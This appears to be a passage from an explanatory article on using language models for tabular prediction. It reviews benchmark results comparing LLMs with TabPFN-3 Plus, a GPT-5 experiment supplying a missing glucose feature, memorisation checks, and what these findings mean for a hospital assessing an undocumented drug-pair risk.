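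For this part of the benchmark, a language model generated 24 artificial datasets modelled on real ones, along with the if-then rules behind them. Five language models then classified rows from these datasets, using prompts that varied in the information they included. The scores are ROC-AUC, averaged over the datasets.

| Information in the prompt | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.573–0.653 |
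| Task description only | 0.581–0.734 |
| 16 labelled examples only | 0.620–0.722 |
| Rules and task description | 0.732–0.862 |
| Rules, task description and 16 examples | 0.714–0.843 |

TabPFN-3 Plus, a tabular foundation model, scored about 0.72 with 16 examples. Language models scored lower when given only rules, but every one of them scored higher than TabPFN-3 Plus when also given a task description. They apparently needed the description to apply the rules.

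The design favours the rules, because they came from the same language model that generated the data. The scores therefore measure how well a model can apply rules that fit the data, not how good an expert's rules would be. Grushina and colleagues also replaced any score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score, reasoning that a consistently wrong ranking can be reversed. A hospital could reverse the ranking only if it had outcome data showing that the ranking was wrong, and it has none for the drug pair.

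Scarce labels are also a different problem from a missing combination. Someone with 16 examples can usually collect more from the same source, and TabPFN-3 Plus kept improving up to 64 examples in another part of the benchmark. The hospital already has 10,000 labelled patients, and adding more from the same source would not help. TabLens didn't test whether language models give correct answers for combinations absent from the examples.

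Yakushev and colleagues removed blood glucose from the training data of a public diabetes dataset and told GPT-5 only that the feature would be available later. GPT-5 used its own knowledge to add glucose to a decision tree. On test data that included glucose, this tree performed about as well as one trained with the feature and better than trees without it.

This experiment shows that a language model can supply information missing from the training table, but it tested an easy case. The link between glucose and diabetes is well known, and the effect of a single feature is simpler than an interaction. The experiment also used only one dataset.

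### Errors and memorised datasets

A language model can apply what it learned in training only if the prompt makes clear what the columns mean. In TabLens, adding real column names and a task description raised the ROC-AUC of the four larger models by 0.10 to 0.14 when they were given no examples. Names like "drug A" and "drug B" would not connect the data to anything a model had learned. Wrong information can be worse than none. Yakushev and colleagues report that deliberately incorrect descriptions could make GPT-5's trees less accurate.

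A model may also have seen the answers in public datasets during its training. Grushina and colleagues probed for memorised tables and flagged two of 24 well-known datasets as likely leaks. All the models scored lower on eight newer datasets, but so did TabPFN-3 Plus, which suggests that these were simply harder.

Yakushev and colleagues tested for memorisation by shuffling the training values and labels while leaving the dataset's description intact. A model that had memorised the answers could still have done well, but GPT-5's performance fell to near the baseline. This suggests that GPT-5 did not rely on memorised answers when it built trees from data. The result is weaker evidence about the glucose experiment, where GPT-5 had to rely on memory and could have drawn on either medical knowledge or the dataset itself.

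If a hospital tested a language model on drug pairs whose risks the hospital already knew, the results would probably overstate the model's ability, because well-documented pairs are the most likely to appear in its training data. For an undocumented pair, the answer may be just as fluent but have no evidence behind it. Asking the model for a mechanism is more useful than asking for a risk. A pharmacologist can check a claim that both drugs depend on the same enzyme, but nobody can check a bare figure of 20% without patients who took both drugs.
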